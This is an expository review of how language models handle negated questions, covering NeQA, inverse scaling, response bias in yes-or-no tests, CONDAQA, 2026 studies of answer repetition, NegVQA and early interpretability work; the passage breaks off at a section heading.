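In *Beyond Positive Scaling*, Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023) built the NeQA test from existing questions and their answer keys. One original question was "Pushing on a pedal is an example of", with "force" as the right answer and "speed" among the wrong ones. A program changed "is" to "isn't" and kept only those two options, so "speed" became correct and "force" incorrect. NeQA has 1,718 questions, 500 from a set of multiple-choice science questions and the rest from the negated statements of Kassner and Schütze. The correct option is A as often as B, so a model that always picks the same letter gets half the questions right.

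Guessing gives about the same score, but a model that knows the original answers and overlooks the negation picks the wrong option nearly every time. Some models came close to this. With example questions and answers in the prompt, an early GPT-3 with extra training scored 9%, and Cohere's largest model scored 8%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the examples taught the models the format of the task but not the effect of the negation.

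Tests with answer options have a fixed answer key, so a program can score them. With two options, however, a score near 50% is ambiguous, since it could come from guessing or from a model that responds to half of the negations. A wrong answer is also weak evidence of a problem with negation if the options are poor. For example, one NeQA question reads "Child does not want?", and the key marks "marriage" as correct and "love" as incorrect.

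### Why larger models did worse

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest with cash prizes for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. An early version of NeQA, with 300 questions, was one of 11 winners among 99 submissions. Small models scored about 50% on it. In many model families, including GPT-3, accuracy fell below that once training used more than roughly 10²² arithmetic operations.

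The contest's organisers paid workers to answer a sample of at least 50 of the questions, such as "A beagle is not a type of ...?" with the options "dog" and "pigeon", and their answers matched the answer key 98% of the time. This partly answers the objection that such questions are too odd for a reader to take literally. The beagle question is as odd as the one about Spain's capital, and a worker who thought "not" was a mistake would have chosen "dog". However, the workers may have seen many negated questions in a row, which would have shown them that "not" was deliberate.

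McKenzie and colleagues attribute the decline to a distractor task, their term for an easier task that a model can perform instead of the real one. Here the distractor is answering the question without its "not". The smallest models can't do either task, so they guess. Larger models learn what a beagle is, which is enough to answer the original question but makes them confidently wrong about the negated one.

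Zhang and colleagues put this explanation into a formula. Let q be the share of original questions that a model answers correctly, and s the share of questions on which it changes its choice after the negation. With two options, the model can get a negated question right in two ways. It either knew the original answer and changed it, or had the original answer wrong and kept it. If the model is equally likely to change right and wrong answers, then

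accuracy on negated questions = q × s + (1 − q) × (1 − s).

Rearranging the right-hand side gives

accuracy on negated questions = 0.5 + 2 × (q − 0.5) × (s − 0.5).

If a model changes fewer than half of its choices, the last bracket is negative, so extra knowledge lowers the score. For example, a model that changes 20% of its choices scores 50% if it guesses on the original questions, but only 26% if it gets 90% of them right. Once a model changes more than half of its choices, extra knowledge raises the score. Zhang and colleagues found that q grew steadily with model size, while the ability to handle negation stayed flat and then rose sharply. Together, these trends make accuracy fall and then recover, producing a U-shaped curve.

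We can also use the formula in reverse to estimate how often a model changed its choice. The table gives these estimates for four large models, based on the scores Zhang and colleagues report for plain prompts without examples. The three "text" models are versions of GPT-3 with further training.

| Model | Original questions correct | Negated questions correct | Estimated share of choices changed |
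|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 davinci | 76% | 33% | 17% |
| Text davinci | 88% | 31% | 25% |
| Text davinci, version 2 | 94% | 56% | 57% |
| Text davinci, version 3 | 95% | 71% | 73% |

The first text model had a slightly lower raw score than plain GPT-3, but the estimates suggest that it responded to negation a little more often. It scored lower because it answered more of the original questions correctly. The estimates are rough, since each score comes from only 100 questions. The method doesn't work at all for smaller models, because they answered the original questions hardly better than chance.

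Zhang and colleagues also measured the handling of negation by testing whether a model could tell an original question from its negated version. The two strongest models did so with 95% and 99% accuracy. From those figures, their formula predicts scores of about 85% and 93% on NeQA, but the models actually scored 56% and 71%. These models could recognise a negation when that was the task but often failed to use it when answering. Their scores came near the predictions only when the prompt included a hint. Zhang and colleagues say they meant the formula to explain the shape of the curves, not to predict exact scores.

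They also chose their 100 questions from those whose original versions larger models clearly answered better than smaller ones. This makes the effect of model size easier to see but exaggerates how strong it would be on an ordinary set of questions.

### Whether the decline reverses

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested four of Google's PaLM models on the contest's version of NeQA. The largest was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the contest. The models, with 1, 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, scored 43.7%, 46.3%, 29.0% and 40.0%. With 300 questions, the rise from 29% to 40% is unlikely to be chance, but it depends on a single model's score. That model still scored below the 50% expected from guessing, although it reached 89% when the prompt included one example with its reasoning written out.

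The same pattern occurs in questions originally written with a negation. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) gives an example from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions: "The second law of thermodynamics tells us that heat doesn't flow from". Small models were most confident in the option that would be right without "doesn't" and least confident in the correct one. This is one example from a group of hard questions, so it doesn't show how common the error is. But the error is harder to blame on the wording, because this is a natural exam question with an obvious purpose.

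Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the rarity of negation in training could delay the recovery. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models of several sizes on film reviews, each followed by a sentence such as "This does suggest it is good". A small share of these sentences contained "not". After one pass through the data, larger models did worse on negated sentences when 0.01% of the training examples were negated. With 0.1%, performance fell and then rose as model size increased, and with 1%, it rose throughout. Making more passes through the data had a similar effect to increasing the share of negated examples.

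That seems to conflict with Kassner and Schütze's experiment, in which BERT was trained on equal numbers of positive and negative sentences and still failed to learn what "not" does. The results probably differ because GPT-2's reviews contained evidence about which ending was right, while BERT's short artificial sentences contained almost none. So the rarity of negation matters, but probably only when the surrounding text lets a model learn what the negation means.

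### NeQA scores in 2026

The newest scores, from 2026, come from *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, which tested only small models, so they are a poor guide to the largest models now in use. Without examples in the prompt, Llama 3.2 scored 38% with 1 billion parameters and 63% with 3 billion. Extra training on negation raised the larger model's score to as much as 73%. This beats the 71% that the paper calls the previous best, but 71% was the best result for a plain prompt, and Zhang and colleagues had already reached 98% with examples that included the reasoning. Each score again comes from 100 questions, so it is uncertain by about 9 or 10 percentage points either way.

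The same paper fine-tuned two older models on part of NeQA and tested them on the rest. BERT-large scored 70% and RoBERTa-large 42%, although RoBERTa is usually the stronger model. Such scores are hard to trust because every question in NeQA contains a negation, so a model can learn to choose whichever option fits the question worse, without reading the "not". A fairer test would mix in the original questions and give credit only when a model gets both versions of a question right.

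### Yes-or-no questions and response bias

The correct answer to a yes-or-no question reverses when the question is negated. Testers can write such questions from any statement with a known truth value and don't need to find plausible wrong options. The main drawback is response bias, a tendency to give one of the two answers regardless of the question.

Another task from the prize contest shows how misleading this bias can be. It asks whether a conclusion follows from two statements, and the correct answer is always "yes". According to Wei and colleagues, the smallest PaLM model scored 100% on it, the next size up 0%, and the largest 76%. The smallest model probably got its perfect score by preferring "yes" rather than by reasoning, and the next one probably preferred "no".

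In a test of negation, a model that always answers "yes" can get the same results as one that ignores negation. Suppose the correct answer to every original question is "yes". Both models get all the originals right and all the negated versions wrong, so both have a repetition rate of 100%. A model that always answers "no" would get every negated question right, and someone who looked only at those would think it handled negation perfectly.

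The remedy is to include original questions whose correct answer is "no". Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) did this in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, where they gave 29 models a test of 14,320 prompts on words such as "probably", "might" and "must". In one prompt, the premise is that Savir must be at the party, and the question is "Is it true that it is probable that Savir will be at the party?" The answer is "yes". The negated version begins "Is it false that", and its answer is "no". Other prompts use inferences that don't hold, such as from "might" to "probably", so the answer to the original question is "no" and the answer to the negated version is "yes".

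Each model therefore has four accuracy scores, for valid and invalid inferences in affirmative and negated form. From these, Hasan and colleagues calculate

bias = accuracy where "yes" is correct − accuracy where "no" is correct

floor = the lower of those two accuracies

loss under negation = average accuracy on affirmative questions − average accuracy on negated questions.

The first four rows of this table are imaginary models, which show what each fault would look like. The others are real results.

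| Model | Valid, affirmative | Valid, negated | Invalid, affirmative | Invalid, negated | Bias | Floor | Loss under negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ignores every negation | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Always "yes" | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always "no" | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 3, 0.6B | 99.7% | 16.0% | 3.0% | 87.8% | 0.84 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
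| GPT-5.4-mini | 67.1% | 71.0% | 88.7% | 23.9% | −0.34 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 4, 31B | 97.7% | 76.1% | 98.0% | 37.2% | −0.20 | 0.68 | 0.41 |

The small Qwen model answers "yes" to nearly everything, as its results on invalid inferences show. On valid inferences alone, it seems to ignore negation, with accuracy falling from 99.7% to 16.0% when the question is negated. Gemma, by contrast, handled affirmative questions almost perfectly and lost 41 percentage points under negation, mostly by answering "no" when asked whether an invalid conclusion was false.

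Hasan and colleagues emphasise the floor, which was above 0.5 in only 9 of the 29 models. It detects bias well, since a model that always gives the same answer scores 0. But it can't separate guessing from ignoring negation, because a model that reasons perfectly about probability and overlooks every negation has a floor of exactly 0.5, the same as random guessing. For negation, the loss in the last column is more informative.

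Negation was not the main reason for the low floors either. When Hasan and colleagues used only the affirmative questions, still only 10 models scored above 0.5. Many models did poorly on the inferences themselves or strongly favored one answer. The setup may have made this worse, because the researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning wherever possible.

### "Incorrect" and "not correct"

Accuracy depended heavily on how the negation was worded. It averaged 52.3% when the questions began with "Is it incorrect that" or "Is it invalid to conclude that", and 33.6% when they used "not correct" or "not valid". Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 17.5%. Hasan and colleagues point out that the "not" wording is ambiguous, since English speakers often use it to invite agreement.

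The ambiguity may account for most of that drop. "Is it not correct that Savir might be at the party?" usually means "Surely he might be?", and a person who agrees will say "yes", but the answer key lists "no" as correct. Sonnet always gave one answer or the other, so its score of 17.5% by the key would be 82.5% under the everyday reading. But a model that ignored the "not" would give the same answers, so these questions can't show whether a model reads English fluently or overlooks negation, and they shouldn't be used to test for either.

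### Simple statements and double negation

Recent models do far better when the reasoning is easy. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote 350 basic questions and four variations on each. For instance, the premises are that the ground is wet if it rains and that it is raining. The original question is "Is the ground wet?" and the negated one is "Is the ground not wet?" A model gets credit only if it answers both correctly, so always answering "yes" or always answering "no" earns none.

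Gu and Chen tested five models in April 2026, two of them at two levels of reasoning effort. The models got both versions right in 92 to 99% of cases. GPT-5.4-mini scored 94.6%, although its floor in the probability test was below chance. The probability test was harder even without negation, since GPT-5.4-mini rejected a third of its valid affirmative inferences. Gu and Chen also let models write text before the final answer, while Hasan and colleagues scored the first word.

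Two negations in one question caused more errors. For questions such as "Is it NOT the case that it is NOT true that cats are mammals?", models answered both the negated version and the original correctly 84.6 to 98.0% of the time. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly, but it got all five versions of a question right only 60.3% of the time.

Gu and Chen also allowed the answer "Cannot be determined", which introduced another kind of response bias. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 wrongly gave that answer to 119 of 250 questions about words like "all" and "some". As a result, its success on negated pairs fell from 98.6% to 92.3%, and a tester who saw only the totals might have attributed the drop to negation.

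These results show that current models can usually reverse a yes-or-no answer about a simple fact, but not that they can name something that is *not* the capital of Spain. Answering "no" to "Is Madrid not the capital of Spain?" only requires judging a statement, and the strong link between Madrid and Spain helps the model get it right. When the model has to name something that isn't the capital, the same link makes it more likely to answer "Madrid", which is wrong.

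### Changing the passage instead of the question

CONDAQA keeps the question the same and edits the passage. Ravichander and colleagues started with Wikipedia passages that contained a negation and had crowdworkers rewrite each one in three ways. The paraphrase edit rewords the negation without changing its meaning, the scope edit changes what the negation applies to, and the affirmative edit removes the negation. The workers then wrote at least three questions about what the original negated statement implied and answered each question for the original passage and all three edits.

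One passage is about alcohol sales during the 2020 coronavirus outbreak. The table pairs simplified versions of it with an invented question, "Could people legally take a bottle of wine to a friend's house?" The first version and the scope edit follow examples in the paper, and the other two are made up.

| Version | What the passage states | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Selling alcohol, and even transporting it, was illegal. | No |
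| Paraphrase edit | The law banned both the sale and the transport of alcohol. | No |
| Scope edit | Selling alcohol was illegal, but transporting it remained legal. | Yes |
| Affirmative edit | Both selling and transporting alcohol remained legal. | Yes |

The finished dataset has 14,182 questions and 219 different cues, from "not" to prefixes such as "il-" and phrases such as "in the absence of". Scope edits changed the answer to 70.6% of the questions, and affirmative edits changed 77.7%. This design gives testers natural passages, a wide range of cues, and questions that are not themselves odd negations. But building the dataset took 36 workers about seven months, and every edited passage needed new answers.

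This test is also open to response bias. About 97% of the answers are "yes", "no" or "don't know", and a model that always answers "no" is right 47.8% of the time. For this reason, Ravichander and colleagues also report group consistency, which gives credit for a question only if the model answers it correctly for all four passages. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025) argues that group consistency is more important than accuracy.

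| Who answered | Accuracy | Group consistency |
|---|---|---|
| People | 91.9% | 81.6% |
| UnifiedQA-v2 3B, fine-tuned on CONDAQA | 73.3% | 42.2% |
| UnifiedQA-v2 11B, not fine-tuned on CONDAQA | 73.1% | 40.0% |
| InstructGPT, without examples | 54.0% | 16.3% |
| BERT-large, fine-tuned on CONDAQA | 46.3% | 2.2% |
| Always "no" | 47.8% | 1.4% |

Some of the gap between the columns is expected, because getting all four passages right is harder than getting one right. A model with a 73.3% chance of answering correctly on each passage, independently of the others, would get all four right about 29% of the time. The best fine-tuned model did better, at 42.2%, because some questions were easier for it than others. The same calculation gives 71% for people, who actually got 81.6%.

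Among questions that model had answered correctly for the original passage, it was right after a scope edit for 91.03% of those whose answer stayed the same, but only 63.23% of those whose answer changed. This suggests that it often kept its first answer when it should have changed it. When an affirmative edit changed the correct answer, the model changed its own in only 43.52% of 1,080 cases. Ravichander and colleagues take this rate as a sign that models are somewhat sensitive to negation, contrary to earlier findings.

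The 2026 results from *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* are no better, though again the models are small. Without fine-tuning on CONDAQA, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 reached 58.9% accuracy and 14.8% group consistency. The 1-billion-parameter version got 48.6% and 2.1%, about the same as always answering "no". The larger model was more accurate on cues of several words (67.5%) than on prefixes and suffixes (56.4%), so a test that uses only "not" may miss some weaknesses.

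*The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar problem in detecting hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements. On one dataset, four small open models had accuracies of 55 to 69% on the original text and 42 to 48% on the negated text.

### Deleting the evidence

A model may give the same answer after a passage edit because it never used the edited sentence. In *Analyzing Semantic Faithfulness of Language Models via Input Intervention on Question Answering*, Chaturvedi, Saha and colleagues (2022) tested for this by deleting the part of a story that contained the answer. One story says that a kitten named Cotton "wasn't alone". XLNet correctly answered "no" to "Did she live alone?", but it still answered "no" after they deleted the evidence.

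BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet kept their answers in about half of such cases. In a separate test, Chaturvedi and colleagues changed the evidence so that it contradicted the original answer. For the question "Was Cotton white?", they described a little kitten named Cotton and wrote that "Cotton was not white". Accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points. InstructGPT also had trouble with both kinds of change.

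If a model answers without using the evidence in a passage, negating that evidence won't change the answer, however well the model handles "not". Tests that edit passages should therefore include a version with the relevant sentence deleted. A failure on negation is clearest when the model changes its answer after the sentence is deleted but keeps it after the sentence is negated.

### Why a negated passage is not a substitute for a negated question

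A negation in a passage changes the stated facts, while a negation in a question changes what the user wants to know. A model could do quite well on CONDAQA by finding the sentence that best matches the question and checking whether that sentence contains a negation. But if it ignored negations in the question, it would answer "Who didn't sign the contract?" with the name of someone who did.

Passage edits also tend to change more than the negation. In the study by Chaturvedi and colleagues, only 10% of the changes simply inserted a negation, because the stories often needed other rewriting to stay coherent. In the alcohol example, the scope edit adds "remained legal", which points directly to the new answer, a clue that a well-made question pair doesn't give.

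The test results are also inconsistent. RoBERTa-large beat BERT-large on CONDAQA in 2026, by 54.1% to 46.8%, but lost to it on NeQA. Neither gap proves much about negation, given the problems with fine-tuning on NeQA, but the reversal means a tester can't use one score to predict the other. In CheckList, a single model failed every item with a negated question and about two thirds of those with a negated passage.

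A small test could separate the two abilities by varying both the passage and the question:

| Passage | "Who signed?" | "Who didn't sign?" |
|---|---|---|
| Anna signed the contract. Ben didn't. | Anna | Ben |
| Anna didn't sign the contract. Ben did. | Ben | Anna |

A model that interprets the passages correctly but ignores negation in the question would answer "Anna" to both questions about the first passage and "Ben" to both questions about the second. It would get every question in the middle column right and every question in the last column wrong. This model would get full marks on a test that changed only the passage and kept the question "Who signed?"

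## How often recent language models repeat the answer

In October 2026, Yoon and colleagues reported how often eight language models repeated a correct answer when the question was negated. The average repetition rate ranged from 37% for Gemma 3-27B, an open model from Google, to 71% for Llama 3.1-8B, an older open model from Meta. The two commercial models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, at 40%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, at 52%.

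The table gives the repetition rate for each source of questions. The first two sources test facts, the next two test reasoning, and the last two contain questions about pictures, which Llama and OLMo cannot process. The last column averages only the four text sources, so it covers the same sources for every model.

| Model | PopQA | RippleEdits | PhantomWiki | SynthWorlds | GQA | PTR | All sources | Text sources only |
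|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-4B | 59.2% | 85.9% | 33.6% | 65.0% | 53.7% | 68.2% | 60.9% | 60.9% |
| Gemma 3-12B | 41.9% | 68.9% | 49.6% | 57.7% | 41.7% | 55.6% | 52.6% | 54.5% |
| Gemma 3-27B | 31.8% | 55.2% | 29.9% | 57.1% | 22.5% | 27.5% | 37.4% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44.6% | 47.5% | 36.7% | 75.5% | 44.8% | 33.8% | 47.1% | 51.1% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 56.7% | 86.5% | 73.2% | 67.8% | – | – | 71.1% | 71.1% |
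| OLMo 3-7B | 43.8% | 68.0% | 34.7% | 69.5% | – | – | 54.0% | 54.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44.7% | 56.4% | 60.9% | 68.4% | 38.6% | 42.9% | 52.0% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 33.7% | 49.0% | 33.0% | 65.1% | 26.3% | 31.4% | 39.7% | 45.2% |

On the text sources alone, GPT-5.6 Luna drops from fourth place to sixth, behind three open models with only 7 to 12 billion parameters.

All eight models repeated the answer more often on RippleEdits than on PopQA, although both test factual knowledge. RippleEdits uses sentences to complete, and a model may be more likely to repeat the usual ending of a familiar sentence than the usual answer to a question. But the two sources also cover different facts, so the format may not be the reason. The SynthWorlds rates are the least certain because that source has only about 420 pairs in the test set, and each rate excludes the pairs whose original question the model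 got wrong.

### Larger Gemma models repeat less

Comparing the three Gemma 3 models shows the effect of size most clearly because they belong to the same family. The repetition rate fell from 61% with 4 billion parameters to 53% with 12 billion and 37% with 27 billion. It fell with each increase in size on five of the six sources. On the sixth, PhantomWiki, the 12-billion-parameter model had the highest rate.

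The larger models also answered more of the original questions correctly, so their rates cover slightly different questions. This difference can explain only a little of the second step. The 27-billion-parameter model got 44.8% of the originals right, compared with 41.9% for the 12-billion-parameter model. Even if the 27-billion-parameter model had never repeated an answer on the extra questions, the rate would have fallen only from 53% to about 49%.

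Qwen3.5-9B repeated the answer less often than the larger Gemma 3-12B, so size is not the only influence. The trend within the Gemma family still fits the rising side of the U-shaped curve from the two-option tests.

### Changed answers usually keep the right type

When a model changed its answer, the new one was of the right answer type in 87 to 98% of cases, depending on the model. Asked what is not the capital of Spain, a model will usually name Madrid or another city. Out of 100 correct answers, Gemma 3-27B repeated about 37, replaced about 61 with something of the right type, and gave an unsuitable reply to one or two. For Llama 3.1-8B, the figures were about 71, 25 and 4.

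The type score does not measure whether the new answer is true, so the 25 and the 61 are upper limits on the number of correct answers. The judge's verdicts on type are also less certain than those on repetition.

### Models repeat confident answers more often

In the six open models, Yoon and colleagues found that, on average, the more confident a model was in its original answer, the more often it repeated that answer when the question was negated. By contrast, a person who is sure that Madrid is the capital of Spain should find it easy to name a city that isn't.

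They measured confidence from the probability p that the model gave each of the n tokens in its answer:

confidence = (log p₁ + log p₂ + ... + log pₙ) / n.

A score closer to zero means the model is more confident. A one-token answer with a probability of 0.9 scores −0.11, and a two-token answer with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 scores −0.40. Yoon and colleagues then ranked each model's correct answers from least to most confident and compared repetition rates across the ranking.

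The strength and shape of the pattern varied between models, and in some of them repetition did not rise steadily with confidence. The pattern is also only a correlation. A model may be more confident about colours than about people's names, and may repeat colours more often for some other reason. Comparing more and less confident answers to one kind of question, such as capitals, would help to rule out such differences between kinds of question.

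If confidence does matter, models may repeat the answer more often on everyday facts, such as famous capitals and inventors, than the table suggests. Many of the benchmark's facts are obscure, and Gemma 3-12B answered only 22% of the original PopQA questions correctly.

### Favourite answers under negation

Models also tend to fall back on particular answers to negated questions. For example, a model might often say "Paris" when asked what is not the capital of some country. That answer is correct for Spain but wrong for France.

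To test for this, Yoon and colleagues grouped each model's questions by the kind of fact they ask for and found the most common answer to the negated questions in each group. They then compared the question pairs whose original answer matched this most common answer with the other pairs. Six models had results on six sources and two had results on four, for a total of 44 comparisons. In 42 of them, the model repeated its answer more often when the original answer matched the most common one. Gemma 3-12B repeated 66% of its answers in the matching pairs and 47% in the others.

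The 42 out of 44 result is weaker evidence than it seems, because repeated answers are counted when identifying the favourite. Suppose a model correctly answers "blue" to 100 questions and "red" to another 100. After negation it repeats "blue" 60 times and "red" 40 times, and it spreads its other 100 answers evenly over ten other colours. This model has no favourite alternative, but "blue" is its most frequent answer to the negated questions. The test would therefore count "blue" as the favourite and show more repetition on the questions originally answered "blue". A fairer test would identify the favourite using only questions with a different original answer. The preferences are probably still real, because experiments on the models' internal workings also provide evidence for them.

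A tendency to favour certain answers can explain only some of the repetition. In Gemma 3-12B, the most frequent answer in a group made up on average about 9% of the answers on PopQA and 20% on the other sources. The model still repeated nearly half of the answers that were not the most frequent in their group.

### Limits of the October 2026 results

The repetition rates cover only the 32 to 54% of original questions that the models answered correctly. The study did not include the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra. The trend within the Gemma family suggests that stronger models would repeat the answer less often, but Claude Sonnet 5 did no better than Gemma 3-27B, so extrapolating would be risky.

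The paper does not say whether the models could reason before answering, and it gives no reasoning settings for GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Sonnet 5. The open models probably answered directly, because the study's internal analyses look for the answer immediately after the prompt. The paper offers no such clue for the two commercial models. If they answered without reasoning, they might do much better in ordinary use.

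### Negated questions about pictures

In *NegVQA*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 7,379 negated questions about pictures, such as "Who did not write this book?" for a picture of a book cover. GPT-4o wrote the negations, and the researchers checked 100 of them and found 97 correct. As in NeQA, each question has two options, and the negation reverses which one is correct. On average, the models were 29.7 percentage points less accurate on the negated questions than on the originals.

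The formula used for NeQA gives an estimate of how often these models kept their choice.

| Model | Original questions correct | Negated questions correct | Estimated share of choices repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 74.3% | 40.3% | 70% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 85.4% | 53.4% | 45% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 88.8% | 57.2% | 41% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 92.2% | 72.7% | 23% |
| Molmo-72B | 87.5% | 74.5% | 17% |

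In the paper's results, Qwen2-VL-72B performs best on the original questions, but Molmo-72B does slightly better than it on the negated ones. The paper nevertheless describes Qwen2-VL-72B as the best performer.

These estimates are broadly similar to the results of Yoon and colleagues, in which models repeated 23 to 68% of their answers about pictures. The best models in NegVQA may look a little better because the test supplies the alternative answer, so the model only has to choose it. The effect of size was less consistent. The Qwen2-VL models improved with every increase in size, the LLaVA-1.5 models got worse, and the Cambrian models fell from 55.7% to 50.3% and then rose to 59.9%.

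The researchers also answered 100 of the negated questions themselves and got 89 right. They attributed nine errors to a lack of specialist knowledge and two to faulty questions, so apparently none came from overlooking a negation. This suggests that people can handle such questions easily, although the researchers knew what the test was about.

Newer models have improved, but not uniformly. Cai, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Skeleton-and-Strategy Prompting*, gave the NegVQA questions to several more recent models. With a plain prompt, the 8-billion-parameter LLaVA-OneVision2 scored 73.2%, about the same as the 72-billion-parameter models in the earlier study. Qwen3VL-8B scored 70.6%, well above the 57.2% of Qwen2-VL-7B, but the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3VL scored 51.0%, no better than its predecessor. Without scores on the original questions, we can't estimate how often these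 models repeated their choices.

Cai and colleagues also wrote 1,000 questions that express absence or exclusion without using the words "not", "no" or "without". Six models scored 47 to 64% on them with a plain prompt, so models also have difficulty when the usual negation words are absent.

Another kind of model scores how well a caption fits a picture instead of answering questions. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025) introduced NegBench, which tests these models on two tasks. In one, the model has to find pictures that contain one thing but not another. In the other, it chooses between captions that differ only in what they affirm or deny. According to *HANCLIP* (2026), many modern models perform near chance on such queries. This weakness is related to repeating an answer after a question is negated, but it is not the same, because these models have no original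 answer to repeat.

### Exam questions with "not" or "except"

*A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) describes a system that runs medical exam questions through an unchanged language model and trains a small add-on to pick an option. With Qwen3-8B as the language model, the system correctly answered 34.9% of questions containing words such as "not", "except" or "least", and 48.7% of the others. All the trained versions did worse on the negated questions, by 5 to 14 percentage points. The paper suggests, but does not test, that the system favours the option most closely related to the topic, which is usually wrong when the question is negated.

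Other models show no such gap. *Harnessing advanced large language models in otolaryngology board examinations* (Hoch, Funk and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 2,576 German questions for ear, nose and throat specialists. GPT-4o answered 60.0% of the negated questions correctly and 54.5% of the others, and GPT-4 did better on the negated questions by a similar margin. The three Gemini models showed no significant difference, while Claude 3 Haiku, the weakest model overall, did worse on negated questions. All these models date from 2024 or earlier.

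In *Turkish MMLU Pro*, Bayram (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, the strongest recent model in these studies, on 6,200 five-option Turkish exam questions. It scored 92.5% on questions that a keyword search had marked as negative and 93.7% on the others, a gap small enough to be due to chance. The model ran at a low reasoning setting and reported reasoning on only 28% of the questions.

Bayram also made a ten-option version by borrowing five options from other questions, and the gap for GPT-6 Astra grew to 25 points. The borrowed options are a more likely cause of this than a serious problem with negation. If a question asks which of several animals is not a mammal, almost any borrowed option that isn't a mammal is also a correct answer. Bayram compared 250 negative questions in both versions and found 66 that the model got right only with five options. In 64 of these, it had switched to a borrowed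 option. A model that ignored the "not" should have picked one of the original options that fit the description.

Even the results with five options are weak evidence that a model understands negation. In a typical question of this kind, every option but one fits the description, so a model can pick the exception even if it ignores the "not". A model can do very well on exam questions and still answer "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain.

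### Whether reasoning helps

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. When asked for a city that is not the capital of Spain, it could first note that the capital is Madrid and then look for a different city, which should make it much less likely to repeat "Madrid". No published study seems to have compared repetition rates on open question pairs with reasoning switched on and off, so the evidence comes from other tests.

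Strong models can still do badly when they have to answer immediately. Hasan and colleagues' probability test switched reasoning off wherever possible, and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 88% on its affirmative questions and 50% on its negated ones. Some of this drop comes from the wording "Does it not follow that ...?", which is ambiguous in the same way as "Is it not correct that ...?" Opus scored at least 60 points lower on that wording than on the other negated wordings. It makes up a fifth of the negated questions, so it probably accounts for about a third of the drop. The models Gu and Chen tested could write before answering and did far better, but on much easier questions.

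The largest PaLM model's accuracy on NeQA rose to 89% when it was given one example with written reasoning, which is more direct evidence that reasoning helps. But the example also showed the model how to treat a negated question, so reasoning may not account for the whole gain.

*None of the Others* (2025) tested a related ability by replacing the correct option in exam questions with "none of the others". The model then has to reject every specific answer, even one that looks familiar. DeepSeek-R1 70B, a reasoning model, lost 10% and 17% of its accuracy on the two English datasets, the smallest loss on each, while GPT-3.5-Turbo lost over 85%. This fits the idea that reasoning helps a model reject a tempting answer, but the test did not negate the questions.

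Written steps can also make a model do worse. Cai and colleagues told their vision-language models to remove the negation, answer the positive question and then choose the other option. This raised the scores of both InternVL3 models on NegVQA but lowered Qwen3VL-2B's from 51.0% to 29.8%. We would expect a score so far below chance from a model that follows the first two steps but skips the last.

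Someone could test this directly with Qwen3.5-9B, which is free to download and belongs to a family of models that can run with or without reasoning. They could give it the question pairs from the October 2026 benchmark in both modes, then compare the repetition rates on the original questions it answers correctly in both.

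## What happens inside a model when a question is negated

Adding "not" to a question changes a model's internal calculations even when the answer stays the same. Two studies from 2026 traced this change through the model and offer different explanations for why it so often fails to affect the answer. Zhou and colleagues attribute the failure to attention in the later layers, which makes the original answer the top-ranked one again. Yoon and colleagues conclude that the model does adjust toward the correct answer, but often too weakly to change the output.

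### Layers, attention heads and neurons

BERT and today's language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token of the prompt and updates these lists layer by layer. The models in the two studies have between 28 and 48 layers, and each layer has two parts:

- **Attention** moves information between tokens. A layer has many attention heads. Each head divides its attention among the tokens it can see, in percentages that add up to 100, and copies a mixture of information from them.
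- **The MLP** (multilayer perceptron) works on each token separately. It contains thousands of neurons, and each neuron adds its own fixed pattern of numbers to the list, in a larger or smaller amount.

After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final token of the prompt into logits for the next word. A "not" can therefore change the answer only if its effect reaches that token. In these models, unlike in BERT, a token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens. In "What is not the capital of Spain?", the words "capital" and "Spain" come after the "not", so their lists can carry its effect to the final token.

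To find out which parts of a model matter, researchers change one part and see whether the answer changes. In activation patching, they save an internal value while the model answers the original question, then insert it at the same place while the model answers the negated one. If the answer changes from "Paris" back to the original answer, "Madrid", the value they replaced carried some of the effect of the "not". In ablation, they switch a part off. Damage to almost any part of a network can change its answers, so a good experiment also includes the same change to randomly chosen parts for comparison.

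Another tool, the logit lens, leaves the model unchanged. It converts the output of a single part directly into logits, which show whether that part raises or lowers each word's score.

Attention heads that seem to help a model handle negation on one set of prompts may not help on another. In *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) found that a few heads, mainly in layers 4 to 6, had the most influence on how this small 2019 model handled negation. When they switched these heads off, negation had less effect on the model's predictions for their own template sentences, but slightly more effect on its predictions for sentence pairs from an outside dataset.

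### Suppression and construction

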